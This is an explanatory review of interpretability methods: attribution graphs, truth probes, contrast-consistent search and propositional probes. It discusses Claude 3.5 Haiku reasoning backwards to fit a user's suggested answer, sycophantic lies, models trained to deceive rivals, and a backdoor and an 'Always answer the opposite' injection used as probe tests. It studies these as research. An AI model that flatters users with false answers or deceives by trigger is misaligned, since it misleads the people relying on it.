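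This is some of the best evidence that a particular answer depended on the content of an intermediate state. The answer changed to one specific city, as it did when California replaced Texas in Gemma, and the suppression tests make it less likely that the swap only activated a pathway the model hadn't been using. We can't infer from this result how much of the original support for "Austin" came through Texas and how much came from the shortcut, because the researchers chose how strongly to activate California.

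The graph also comes closer to a proposition than a dictionary lookup does. No single node represents "Dallas is in Texas", but the edge from "Dallas" to "Texas" plays much the same role, since it takes the model from the city to the state. The nodes at either end of that edge are less precise than their labels suggest. One feature in the "Texas" group activates on text about law and government in Texas. If the group's effect came mostly from such features, the model might be representing something narrower than "Dallas is in Texas", such as which state's government Dallas comes under.

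### Why a model answers when it doesn't know

Lindsey and colleagues traced how the features that mark a subject as known or unknown lead to an answer or a refusal. Claude 3.5 Haiku had no information about the name Michael Batkin, and when they asked it which sport he plays, it apologised and declined to answer. In the graph, a group of "can't answer" features received input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant, so refusal was the default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthened it.

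When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

A false answer that arose naturally seems to have the same cause. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Several of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. When the researchers asked about Josh Batson, one of their own team, these features were inactive and the model answered that it couldn't name a paper.

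This explains why the model answered at all, but not why it chose that particular title. Lindsey and colleagues suppose that the model guessed, choosing a well-known paper from Karpathy's field. If so, the model didn't hold a false belief that Karpathy wrote the paper, and trying to correct such a belief would not address the error.

The circuit is also incomplete. The researchers needed feature strengths well above the natural ones to get these effects, and activating the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt wasn't enough to produce a refusal. A graph also shows only active features, so a claim that depends on a feature being inactive is harder to trace. The team found that the "can't answer" group mattered for Jordan by comparing that prompt with the one about Batkin.

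### Arithmetic worked backwards

Haiku worked back from the user's suggested answer of 4 and gave 0.8 for the cosine of 23,423. The graph for 0.8 began at the "4" in the user's remark and the 5 that the model was about to multiply by. Both fed features for dividing 4 by 5, which activated features for saying "8". Suppressing any group of features along this path weakened the groups after it.

Lindsey and colleagues compared this with a problem the model could solve, the square root of 0.64, where the graph ran through the square root of 64. They then changed the answer the user suggested in each problem. In the cosine problem, the model's steps changed every time to arrive at the new suggestion. In the square root problem, the model always computed 8 as the square root of 64 and reached the correct answer, despite some second-guessing.

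The combination is persuasive because the graph predicted a difference in behaviour that anyone can check without looking inside the model. It supports matching the claim about the cosine to the proposition "the final answer is 4", which the user supplied. The graph doesn't show whether the model also represented 0.8 as false or as a guess.

### Where the method fails

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the mechanisms they describe are a small fraction of what the model did. Not finding a suspicious route in a graph is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

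Sometimes the transcoder can't reconstruct the activations. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malicious software, disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

Frozen attention causes a more basic problem. The graph shows the information that attention moved between positions, but not why the model attended there. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model in which year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph for the answer "B" led back to features on the tokens after that option's letter, but it didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right, so it left out the belief behind the answer. They later found three features that mark the correct option, and interventions showed that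 these were crucial.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns and added the results to the graphs. An attention score depends jointly on two positions, so it breaks down into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. If each position has a hundred active features, a single score involves 10,000 pairs.

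Time is another limit, because a person has to read each graph. Lindsey and colleagues say that when a graph works, a practised reader can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, though validation takes longer. The transcoder also has to be trained, but only once per model. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training one with 2 million features for Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features, the estimate was 3,844 hours.

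### A claim spread over several tokens

Each graph explains one token, but a model may settle on a claim before or after the token a researcher chooses. The clearest example of settling early is a rhyming couplet that the model Haiku had to complete. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku ended the second with "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Replacing them with "green" features at the line break changed the last word, but doing so at any other position had no effect.

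The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break, so a graph for a late token can reveal an early decision. But a graph for the first word of the line would have explained only that word, even though the planned ending helped shape the words before it. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

Names and titles pose the reverse problem. Once the model has written the first words of "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", those words are part of its input. A graph for "Convolutional" may lead mostly to the earlier words of the title rather than to whatever made the model choose that paper for Karpathy. The researcher should trace the first token that rules out other papers. If no single token does, the researcher needs several graphs and has to work out how they fit together.

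### Graphs made of neurons

Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with the model's own neurons, keeping only the most active neurons, and found the neurons clearly worse. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues objected that this comparison selected neurons by their activity rather than their influence on the output. Their own method runs the original model normally. On the backward pass, it holds the attention patterns and other nonlinear factors at their values from that run, then multiplies each neuron's activation by the resulting gradient.

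They first tested it on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a grammar task. For example, after "The athlete that the managers", the model should prefer "like" to "likes". The model kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb when they set all but about 200 of its MLP neurons to their average values, and lost nearly all of it when they set only those 200 to their averages.

Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas experiment in the chat version of the model. Tracing picked out 257 neurons, and the researchers selected 23 of them by hand, using their descriptions. These 23 fell into six groups that matched the ones in Claude. Suppressing the two "Texas" neurons made the model name other state capitals, and changing the strength of any group except "state" changed the top answer. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could change the answer from the capital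 to the state.

The researchers knew which groups to look for, so the matching labels are weaker evidence than the effects on the output. Still, finding a similar route in another company's model with another kind of unit makes it unlikely that the step through Texas is an artifact of the transcoder. Using neurons also avoids training a transcoder and the reconstruction errors it introduces, but the graph can still be large. On the grammar task, keeping over 80 per cent of the model's preference took roughly 100,000 edges.

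Open models make this kind of repetition possible. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published work on Neuronpedia in which researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind replicated and extended circuit tracing.

Labelling by hand takes hours, and two papers from 2026 automate it. *ADAG*, by the same four researchers as the neuron study, describes each group of neurons by what activates it and what it promotes, then has Claude Opus 4.6 summarise the descriptions. The researchers applied it to the questions about capitals and to cases of harmful medical advice. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* also uses language models to do the annotation. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues found human labels generally more reliable than those from their automated system, so a claim matched through automatic labels still needs an intervention to support it.

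### Tracing an answer to retrieved documents

Retrieval-augmented generation systems search a collection of documents and put the passages they find into the prompt. A claim may then depend on one of those passages and not on anything the model learned in training. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (May 2026) used attribution graphs to study why such systems give wrong answers even when the necessary evidence is in the prompt. They traced influence between transcoder features in Llama 3 8B Instruct and then summed it by token, so each node in their graphs is a token position at a particular layer.

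The study compared 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each of three sets of questions that require combining several passages. Graphs for correct answers had longer paths and denser connections, and their influence was less concentrated in a single node. A classifier trained on the graphs recognised correct answers about 11.5 per cent better, on average, than the model did when asked to judge its own answer. The shape of a graph may partly reflect how hard or how long the question was, so these results are better evidence that the shape is a useful warning sign than that it identifies a cause of errors.

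Guo and colleagues came closer to identifying a cause. They studied 667 questions, each supplied with both relevant and distracting passages. When the model answered wrongly, the question's words influenced each other less and had more influence on answer words that matched the retrieved text. They interpret this as the model relying on passages that resemble the question before it has properly processed the question. To test this, they multiplied attention among the question's words by 1.5 and attention to the documents by 0.5 in early layers, and strengthened attention between the question and the answer's words in later layers. Accuracy rose from 56.5 to 61.6 per cent, or about 34 more correct answers.

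The gain suggests that these errors come partly from how the model divides its attention. The graphs can't explain why the model attended to the wrong passage, because they too hold attention fixed. Their nodes are tokens without labelled features, so they can help identify which text an answer drew on, but not which proposition the model took from it.

### Why researchers don't just read the weights

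If researchers could read the links between features, such as the one from "Dallas" to "Texas", directly from the model's weights, they could look for a standing belief without tracing every prompt on which it might matter. For any two features, they can calculate a virtual weight, which measures how much the direction that one writes overlaps with the direction that the other reads. But all features share the same residual stream, so even features that are never active together can have a large virtual weight between them. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, say that avoiding these accidental links, called interference weights, was their main reason for making graphs of single prompts.

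Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found such links in a trained one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters, described in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They replaced the model's MLP with a transcoder and wrote out all the connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million virtual weights. They then measured how much a weight affects the model's output and whether removing it makes the predictions better or worse.

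The token "IN" had its largest direct weight to the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so any effect of that weight made the prediction worse. The model nevertheless completed "ACETYLCHOLIN" correctly with "E". The direct path from the last token most strongly promoted "Mrs", attention "ely" and the MLP "ATION", but "E" was the only continuation that all three promoted fairly strongly.

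Removing the 70 per cent of weights with the least effect raised the model's prediction loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3. But about half of the weights in a random sample were helpful on average, and keeping even 2 per cent of them all would leave about twice as many numbers as the original model had. The size of a virtual weight from "Dallas" to "Texas" would therefore be poor evidence of whether a model had learned where Dallas is. Measuring the helpfulness of every weight took too much computation even in this tiny model, so a researcher who wants to know whether Claude uses that link still has to trace it on a particular prompt.

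## Testing a candidate proposition with contrast pairs and truth probes

A dictionary lookup or an attribution graph yields labelled concepts and links between them, but someone has to write out the propositions they suggest, such as "Dallas is in Texas". A researcher can then test whether the model represents a proposition as true, usually with a contrast pair. The researcher runs the model on one sentence that affirms the proposition and one that denies it, and a probe compares the activations.

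### From a claim to a contrast pair

Suppose a model has just answered the question about Dallas with "Austin". A researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Restate the claim so that it makes sense on its own: "Austin is the capital of the state that contains Dallas." Each candidate belief behind the claim, such as "Dallas is in Texas", needs a pair of its own.
2. Turn the statement into a question and answer it both ways: "Is Dallas in Texas? Yes" and "Is Dallas in Texas? No".
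3. Run the model on each text and save the activation at the last token, in a chosen layer. Attention only looks backwards, so this is the one position that can draw on the whole text.
4. From the "Yes" activation, subtract the average activation of many texts that end in "Yes". Do the same for "No".
5. Apply a probe to both results and compare its readings.

The subtraction is necessary because the two texts differ in their last word, "Yes" or "No", as well as in whether they are true. Without it, a probe could separate every pair just by detecting the word "Yes".

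The averages and the probe require many pairs about other questions, so a single pair is useless on its own. Once the averages and probe are ready, testing each new candidate takes only two runs of the model.

The simplest way to train the probe uses statements that people have labelled true or false. Marks and Tegmark introduced it in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023):

direction = average activation of true statements − average activation of false statements

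A difference-of-means probe uses the direction from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones. It classifies a new statement as true if its activation lies past the midpoint between the two averages along that direction. Marks and Tegmark reported that this probe identified truth directions better than other linear probes. They also found evidence, some of it from interventions, that large enough models represent the truth of simple statements along a line.

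Labels are a problem because researchers can only label statements whose truth they already know, but they most need the probe for statements whose truth they don't know. Some claims, such as value judgements, have no agreed answer. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) trains the probe to output 0.5 for value judgements.

### Contrast-consistent search

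In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to train the probe without labels. It relies on the logical rule that exactly one of a statement and its denial is true.

The probe gives each text a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ for the "No" text:

*p* = σ(θ · φ + *b*)

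Here φ is the activation after the subtraction, training adjusts the direction θ and the offset *b*, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training makes this loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

loss = (*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero when at least one of them is 0, which pushes the probe to take sides. After training, both *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻ should be the probability that the answer is "Yes", so the truth estimate is their average:

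estimate = ½(*p*⁺ + (1 − *p*⁻))

| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss | Truth estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

A probe that answers 0.5 to everything satisfies the first term, and one that answers 0 to everything satisfies the second, so the loss needs both terms. The last row swaps the two probabilities in the first row. The loss stays the same, but the estimate now favours "No", so CCS can't determine which end of its direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy, so no probe could score below 50 per cent. They suggest that statements joined by "and" could identify the "true" end without labels.

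The estimate of 0.85 is also not the model's credence. A pair scored 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.16, while a pair scored 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards extreme values even when the model is unsure. Levinstein and Herrmann make this point in *Still no lie detector for LLMs* and conclude that such a probe could at best identify what a model believes outright.

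Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten sets of questions. Across five models, it averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers after a correction for their bias towards one answer, and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. The researchers then put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8. This result matters most for matching because it suggests that the activations still carried the right answer when the output was wrong. But the misleading examples did not lower the accuracy of most of the models, so the evidence comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

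### Any yes-or-no property can fit

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would be consistent across negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no property of a question can be consistent in this way. If *h* is 1 for questions that have the property, such as an even number of letters, and 0 for those that don't, then a probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* has zero loss on every question, and its truth estimate is *h*.

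The proof shows that these probes exist, but not that a linear probe can be one of them or that training will find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They built each contrast pair from a positive or negative film review, completing the prompt once with "positive" and once with "negative".

In the first experiment, half the prompts, chosen at random, ended with "Banana" and the rest with "Shed". CCS and two other label-free methods had classified the original reviews well, but their accuracy fell to 50 per cent when these words were added. Many of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly, while others that differed only in their random starting values did not.

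The second experiment is closer to a real conversation. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and gave her opinion of the review, again chosen at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may instead have detected whether the word at the end of the prompt matched the word Alice used. In an instruction-tuned model, the effect was similarly clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

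In a third experiment, the prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic and always mislabeling those about companies because she disliked capitalism, but it never gave her opinion of the text in question. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. The other label-free methods mostly gave the right topic.

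These results are a serious problem for any claim that might depend on what a user wrote. If a user has said that the answer is Austin, a CCS probe might detect the user's opinion instead of whether the model represents the answer as true. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated consistency tests to have the same problem, because a model that can simulate other people probably also represents their beliefs, which are just as consistent as its own.

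CCS may also owe little of its success to its loss. In the same study, it agreed with principal component analysis (PCA) more often than two independent methods would. PCA ignores consistency and finds the direction along which the differences between "Yes" and "No" activations vary most. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) re-examined the loss and found that one of its terms is necessary for a different reason than Burns and colleagues gave. The paper replaces the loss with a purely linear problem, which makes the method easier to understand but doesn't remove the ambiguity about which consistent property it has found.

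### Why probes failed on "not"

Training a probe with labels largely avoids the problem with Alice, and it worked well throughout the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues. But the labelled probes that Levinstein and Herrmann had examined earlier failed on sentences with "not", and most did worse than chance. New probes trained on the affirmative version of every test sentence, plus 550 labelled negations about companies, still had poor accuracy on negated scientific facts.

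CCS did no better. On LLaMA 30B, an open Meta model, linear CCS probes reached near-perfect losses of 0.002 to 0.004 but were 53 to 56 per cent accurate. All these readings came from the last eight layers, and one reader of the post commented that middle layers tend to carry more abstract information.

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered an explanation in *Truth is Universal*: models separate true from false statements along two directions and not one. The general direction, *g*, points the same way for every true statement. The other, *s*, depends on polarity, which is whether the statement contains a negation. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let π be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then roughly

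τ*g* + τπ*s*

A true affirmative statement contributes *g* + *s*, and a true negated one contributes *g* − *s*. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction *g* + *s*. Its reading on a true negated statement is

(*g* + *s*) · (*g* − *s*) = |*g*|² − |*s*|²

If *s* is longer than *g*, this is negative, and the probe classifies true negations as false. Training on both kinds of sentence fixes this, because the average of the two learned directions, *g* + *s* and *g* − *s*, is *g*.

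The method in *Truth is Universal* for finding both directions classified simple statements with 94 per cent accuracy. In 52 more realistic scenarios, it detected falsehoods written by LLaMA3-8B-Instruct with 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 79 per cent for an ordinary labelled probe and 73 per cent for CCS. In a discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether *g* might be a blend of narrower features, for instance one that reverses in French. The reply was that nobody can rule this out, since nobody can test every kind of text.

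Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer. They measured probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. In Llama 3.1 8B, the polarity direction accounted for about 38 per cent of the truth-related variance at layer 7, and the general direction for about 10 per cent. A probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUROC near 0 on negated sentences in layers 4 to 10, as the formula predicts when *s* is longer. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had worked, the two directions were about equal. In the middle layers the general direction was dominant, and the same probe also worked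 on negated sentences. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the computation and isn't a universal property of models. A probe at an early layer can therefore confidently classify a true claim as false, or a false one as true.

### How far a truth direction carries

A truth probe is useful for matching only if it works on the claim being tested, which will rarely resemble the probe's training data. Two papers from June 2025 reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether probes generalise. Bao and colleagues found in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that truth probes generalise well, and that more capable models represent truth more consistently under negation. Azizian and colleagues found in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that the truth directions for different tasks are largely perpendicular, and that training on a mixture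 of tasks doesn't fix the failures to generalise.

Part of the disagreement comes from studying different things. Poulis and colleagues point out that Azizian and colleagues studied whether a model's own answers are correct, while most work on truth directions uses statements that the model only reads. Someone checking a claim the model has just made is interested in the model's own answers, but usually has a probe trained on statements it only read.

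Another part may come from how similarity between probes is measured. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B for five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of them transferred well to the others. The activations varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192, so the ordinary angle between two probe directions mostly reflects dimensions that don't affect the probes' readings. When the researchers weighted each dimension by how much the activations varied along it, similarity between probes explained 98 per cent of the variation in transfer, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary angle. Two probe directions can therefore be nearly perpendicular and still rank statements alike. This weakens Azizian and colleagues' geometric argument, but not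 the transfer failures they measured directly.

Ying and colleagues also found cases where probes transferred poorly. They asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again after introducing a user with relevant expertise and a preferred answer. If the model changed its answer to agree with the user, they counted it as a sycophantic lie. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55 on average on these cases and on a set where the model was told to play a dishonest person. A probe trained on all the data together did well on every set, so a general direction exists, even though probes trained on narrower data don't learn it. Transfer to sycophancy was better in the base model, before chat training, at 0.74 compared with 0.62 in the chat model. Chat training seems to make the model represent sycophantic answers less like other falsehoods.

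A truth probe trained on encyclopedia facts is close to useless for detecting answers that a model gives to please the user. This limitation matters because pleasing the user is one of the main explanations for a false answer, other than an honest error.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows how a probe's training data can cause such failures. It uses models that answer truthfully to allies and deceptively to rivals. On ally trials, the true answer is always the answer the model is supposed to give, so a probe trained only on those trials cannot learn to tell the two apart. Tested on rival trials, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006, an almost perfect reversal. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 at the same layer, so the activations did contain the truth, but the first probe had learned to read the prescribed answer. Levinstein and Herrmann had worried about the same kind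 of coincidence in sets of settled facts.

Probes also do worse on harder statements. Poulis and colleagues gave their models statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Even a probe trained on these statements scored only 0.82. One trained on lists of two cities, which a model can check without real counting, scored 0.57 on the longer lists. Probes for arithmetic also got worse with each extra operation. "Austin is the capital of the state that contains Dallas" also depends on an intermediate result, so separate pairs for "Dallas is in Texas" and "Austin is the capital of Texas" are probably safer than one pair for the whole claim.

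The wording around a statement also changes the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the one for the bare statement. A probe should therefore use the same wording in training and in use, though adding the question also improved transfer from arithmetic to facts.

### Reading whole facts from a passage

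Truth probes test one complete sentence at a time, and someone has to supply it. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, assembled propositions from parts. From the activations on "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", their method should recover both facts without anyone guessing them first. Chalmers cites this work as an existing example of propositional interpretability. A precursor, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), decoded the contents of beakers in a small text world by comparing the model's activations with encoded descriptions of each possible state.

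The first stage uses one probe for names and one for each type of attribute (countries, occupations and foods). Each possible value has its own direction, which is the average activation where that value is present minus the average over all values. At every token, the country probe picks the country whose direction fits best, or none if no fit exceeds a threshold.

This gives "Alice", "Bob", "Laos" and "Peru", which is still only a list of concepts. Linking them is the problem of binding. Earlier work had found that a name's activation is roughly the sum of two vectors, one for the name itself and one that marks which attributes belong with it:

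activation at "Alice" = vector for Alice + binding vector 1

activation at "Laos" = vector for Laos + binding vector 1′

The binding vectors of "Bob" and "Peru" form another matching pair. To find the subspace where these vectors lie, Feng and colleagues first erased the difference between the two names' binding vectors by moving both to their midpoint, and did the same for the two countries. The model could then only guess who lived where. Next, they nudged the two names in opposite directions, *x* and −*x*, and the two countries by *y* and −*y*, and measured the probability *F* of a correct answer. It starts at 0.5 and rises only if *x* and *y* match. For small nudges,

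*F*(*x*, *y*) ≈ 0.5 + *x*ᵀ*Hy*

where the matrix *H* is the mixed second derivative of *F*. The strongest directions in *H* are the ones the model uses to link names with attributes, and 50 of them, out of 5,120 dimensions, were enough. When the researchers exchanged only this part of two names' activations, the model answered as if the two people had swapped countries. This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy, because it shows that the model relies on these directions.

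The last stage goes through the attributes and assigns each one to the name with the most similar binding vector. Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences about two people in Tulu-2-13B, a chat version of Llama 2. They then tested them on short stories, on Spanish translations and in settings designed to make the model answer wrongly. The scores here are the number of facts that appear in both the decoded and the correct set, divided by the number that appear in either:

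| Text | Asking the model | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Template sentences after "Always answer the opposite" | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Short stories after "Always answer the opposite" | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations, model trained to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The instruction to answer the opposite represents a prompt injection, in which hostile text changes a model's behaviour. It halved the accuracy of the model's answers but barely changed the accuracy of the probes. The training on Spanish represents a backdoor, a hidden fault that a trigger activates. In that test, the model's answers contained no correct facts. The probes still recovered most of the facts, but they got all six right in only 9 per cent of passages.

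The third setting, gender bias, used passages that stated the gender of people in stereotyped occupations, such as a female chief executive. The probes were less biased than the model's answers but still biased, which suggests that stereotypes affect both how the model links the facts and how it answers questions about them.

In these settings, the decoded facts are good evidence that the model represented what the passage said, but weaker evidence that it believed the passage. The probes would presumably recover "Greg is a nurse" just as well from a passage labelled as fiction, because they don't measure whether the model takes the passage to be true.

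The method also works only in a closed world of three relations and four types of value, each with 14 to 60 members. It can infer the relation from the attribute, because a country always goes with "lives in". This inference fails for a fact such as "Alice fears Bob", where both parts are names and the order matters. Even with three people in a passage, the similarity measure no longer clearly separated the second from the third.

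Feng and colleagues hoped to extend the probes to facts that change. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) suggests this will be difficult. Its passages describe boxes whose contents change, and its probes found no consistent record of all the boxes at the last token, even in Llama 3.1 70B. Any probe for such passages would have to combine evidence from several positions.

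A propositional probe could help test one possible explanation for the answer "Austin", that the model took it from something the user wrote. The probe can't find "Dallas is in Texas" if the prompt never states it, because Feng and colleagues built their probes to read facts from the passage, not facts the model recalls from its weights.

### A text the model did not write

Contrast pairs can test recalled facts, but in a new text. The model settles on "Austin" at the final word of the original prompt, "is". The contrast pair measures an activation at "Yes" or "No" in a separate run, after someone has written out the whole statement, so nothing at that position can have produced the original answer. The probe measures how the model judges "Dallas is in Texas" when given that statement.

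For common facts, a probe reading of "true" does little to distinguish between explanations, because a capable model will presumably produce that reading whichever route led it to "Austin". A reading of "false" would be more useful. If the probe is reliable for that kind of statement, a "false" reading makes it hard to argue that the model combined two stored facts.

The test also depends on which candidates the researcher thought of. Sharkey and colleagues note that probing can only identify concepts people were already looking for, and that even CCS needs a dataset with clear positive and negative cases. If the model answered "Austin" because the user hoped for it, but the researcher didn't test "The user hopes the answer is Austin", the probe would still classify the two geographical facts as true, and they would look like the beliefs the answer depended on.

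A researcher could make the test more realistic by placing the original conversation before each contrast pair, so that the model judges the statement in context. But that conversation contains the answer "Austin" and may contain the user's opinion, and the experiments with Alice suggest that a probe may then detect whether "Yes" agrees with the earlier text. Leaving the conversation out avoids this problem, but the test then misses anything the model began to represent during it.

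The probe is also hard to apply to the original run. Just before "Austin" there is no finished statement to judge, and a direction learned from questions about truth may not exist in the same form when the model is answering a question. Even a probe that worked there would show only what the model represents at that moment. When Ying and colleagues added their general truth direction to a smaller Llama model's activations, the model became slightly worse at preferring correct answers, while adding most of the directions specific to one kind of truth made it slightly better. The direction that detects truth most generally may therefore not be the one the model uses to choose its words.

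## When the state a probe reads is not the state that drives the answer

A probe can accurately read information that a network never uses. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) shows this in a task simple enough for researchers to determine the true mechanism. In small transformers that processed sequences of nested brackets, probes could read how deeply the brackets were nested, how far apart they were in the nested structure, and which bracket was the latest still open. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the latest open bracket destroyed it.

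Researchers disagree about whether the features a language model uses to judge truth also drive its answers. Some think a model might judge "Dallas is in Texas" with one set of features and choose its words with another. A truth probe could then classify every proposition correctly without revealing anything about why the model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Others think the model uses one mechanism for both, and that probes and feature dictionaries make it look like two by dividing it in the wrong places.

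### Tracing a probe's score

An attribution graph normally explains one token, so it can miss anything the model represents but doesn't express. Suppose a harassment report quotes an insult and the model continues with "removed". A graph for "removed" needn't show how the model recognised the insult. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, introduced concept-targeted attribution, which starts the graph from a probe's score:

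score = θ · *x*

Here *x* is the residual stream at one layer and token position, and θ is the direction the probe learned for a concept. The method then traces influence back through the features of a cross-layer transcoder, as in an ordinary graph.

Researchers trained probes for toxicity, positive sentiment, multi-step reasoning and truth on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The graphs can show what a probe relies on. For example, the toxicity score depended heavily on two first-layer features that fire on insults and expletives.

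For 50 prompts per concept, they made one graph for the probe's score and another for the next token. They then ablated the features found only in the probe's graph, only in the token's graph, or in both. Each cell for Gemma gives the probe's score after the ablation, followed by the share of prompts where the most likely next token changed:

| Concept | Original score | Probe-only features removed | Token-only features removed | Shared features removed |
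|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3; 0% | 101.8; 100% | 36.5; 38% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1; 0% | 28.7; 100% | 0.6; 30% |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4; 0% | −20.9; 92% | −11.2; 17% |
| Truth | 41.9 | 29.8; 25% | 41.8; 100% | 2.9; 67% |

Removing token-only features changed nearly every token but barely changed the probe's output. On Llama, removing them changed every token, while removing probe-only features changed none. Palit and colleagues conclude that knowing and saying use separable circuits.

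This conclusion is too strong, partly because the method builds in some of the separation. A feature counts as token-only if the graphs show that it influences the token but has little influence on the probe, so the ablations mostly confirm that the graphs measured those features' influence correctly. Any token-only features in layers after the one the probe reads couldn't have affected the probe's score, whatever they represented.

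The overlap is a better measure of how separate the circuits are, and it is large. Judging by average set sizes on Gemma, 46 to 60 per cent of the features in a probe's graph were also in the token's graph. The token-only sets were larger than the probe-only sets, and about four times as large for reasoning. Palit and colleagues report no ablations of random sets of the same size, so some of the changed tokens may come from removing several hundred features at once.

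### Why truth is the weak case

Truth is the most important of the four concepts for matching claims to beliefs, and it shows the weakest separation. Removing the probe-only features lowered Gemma's truth score by only 29 per cent, yet it changed the next token on a quarter of the prompts. Removing the shared features lowered the score by 93 per cent and changed the next token on two thirds of the prompts. Most of what the truth probe read therefore depended on features that also helped to choose the next token. Palit and colleagues suggest that checking facts relies on more widely distributed resources, some of which the model also uses to generate text.

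The Llama results add little evidence about truth, because the truth probe was right 55 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing, and the probe-only set contained about 11 features.

It is also unclear how far Gemma's probe measured truth. Its most informative features included one that fires on place names, which would help the probe with false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Palit and colleagues call another feature a truth detector, but their appendix describes it as specialising in city names.

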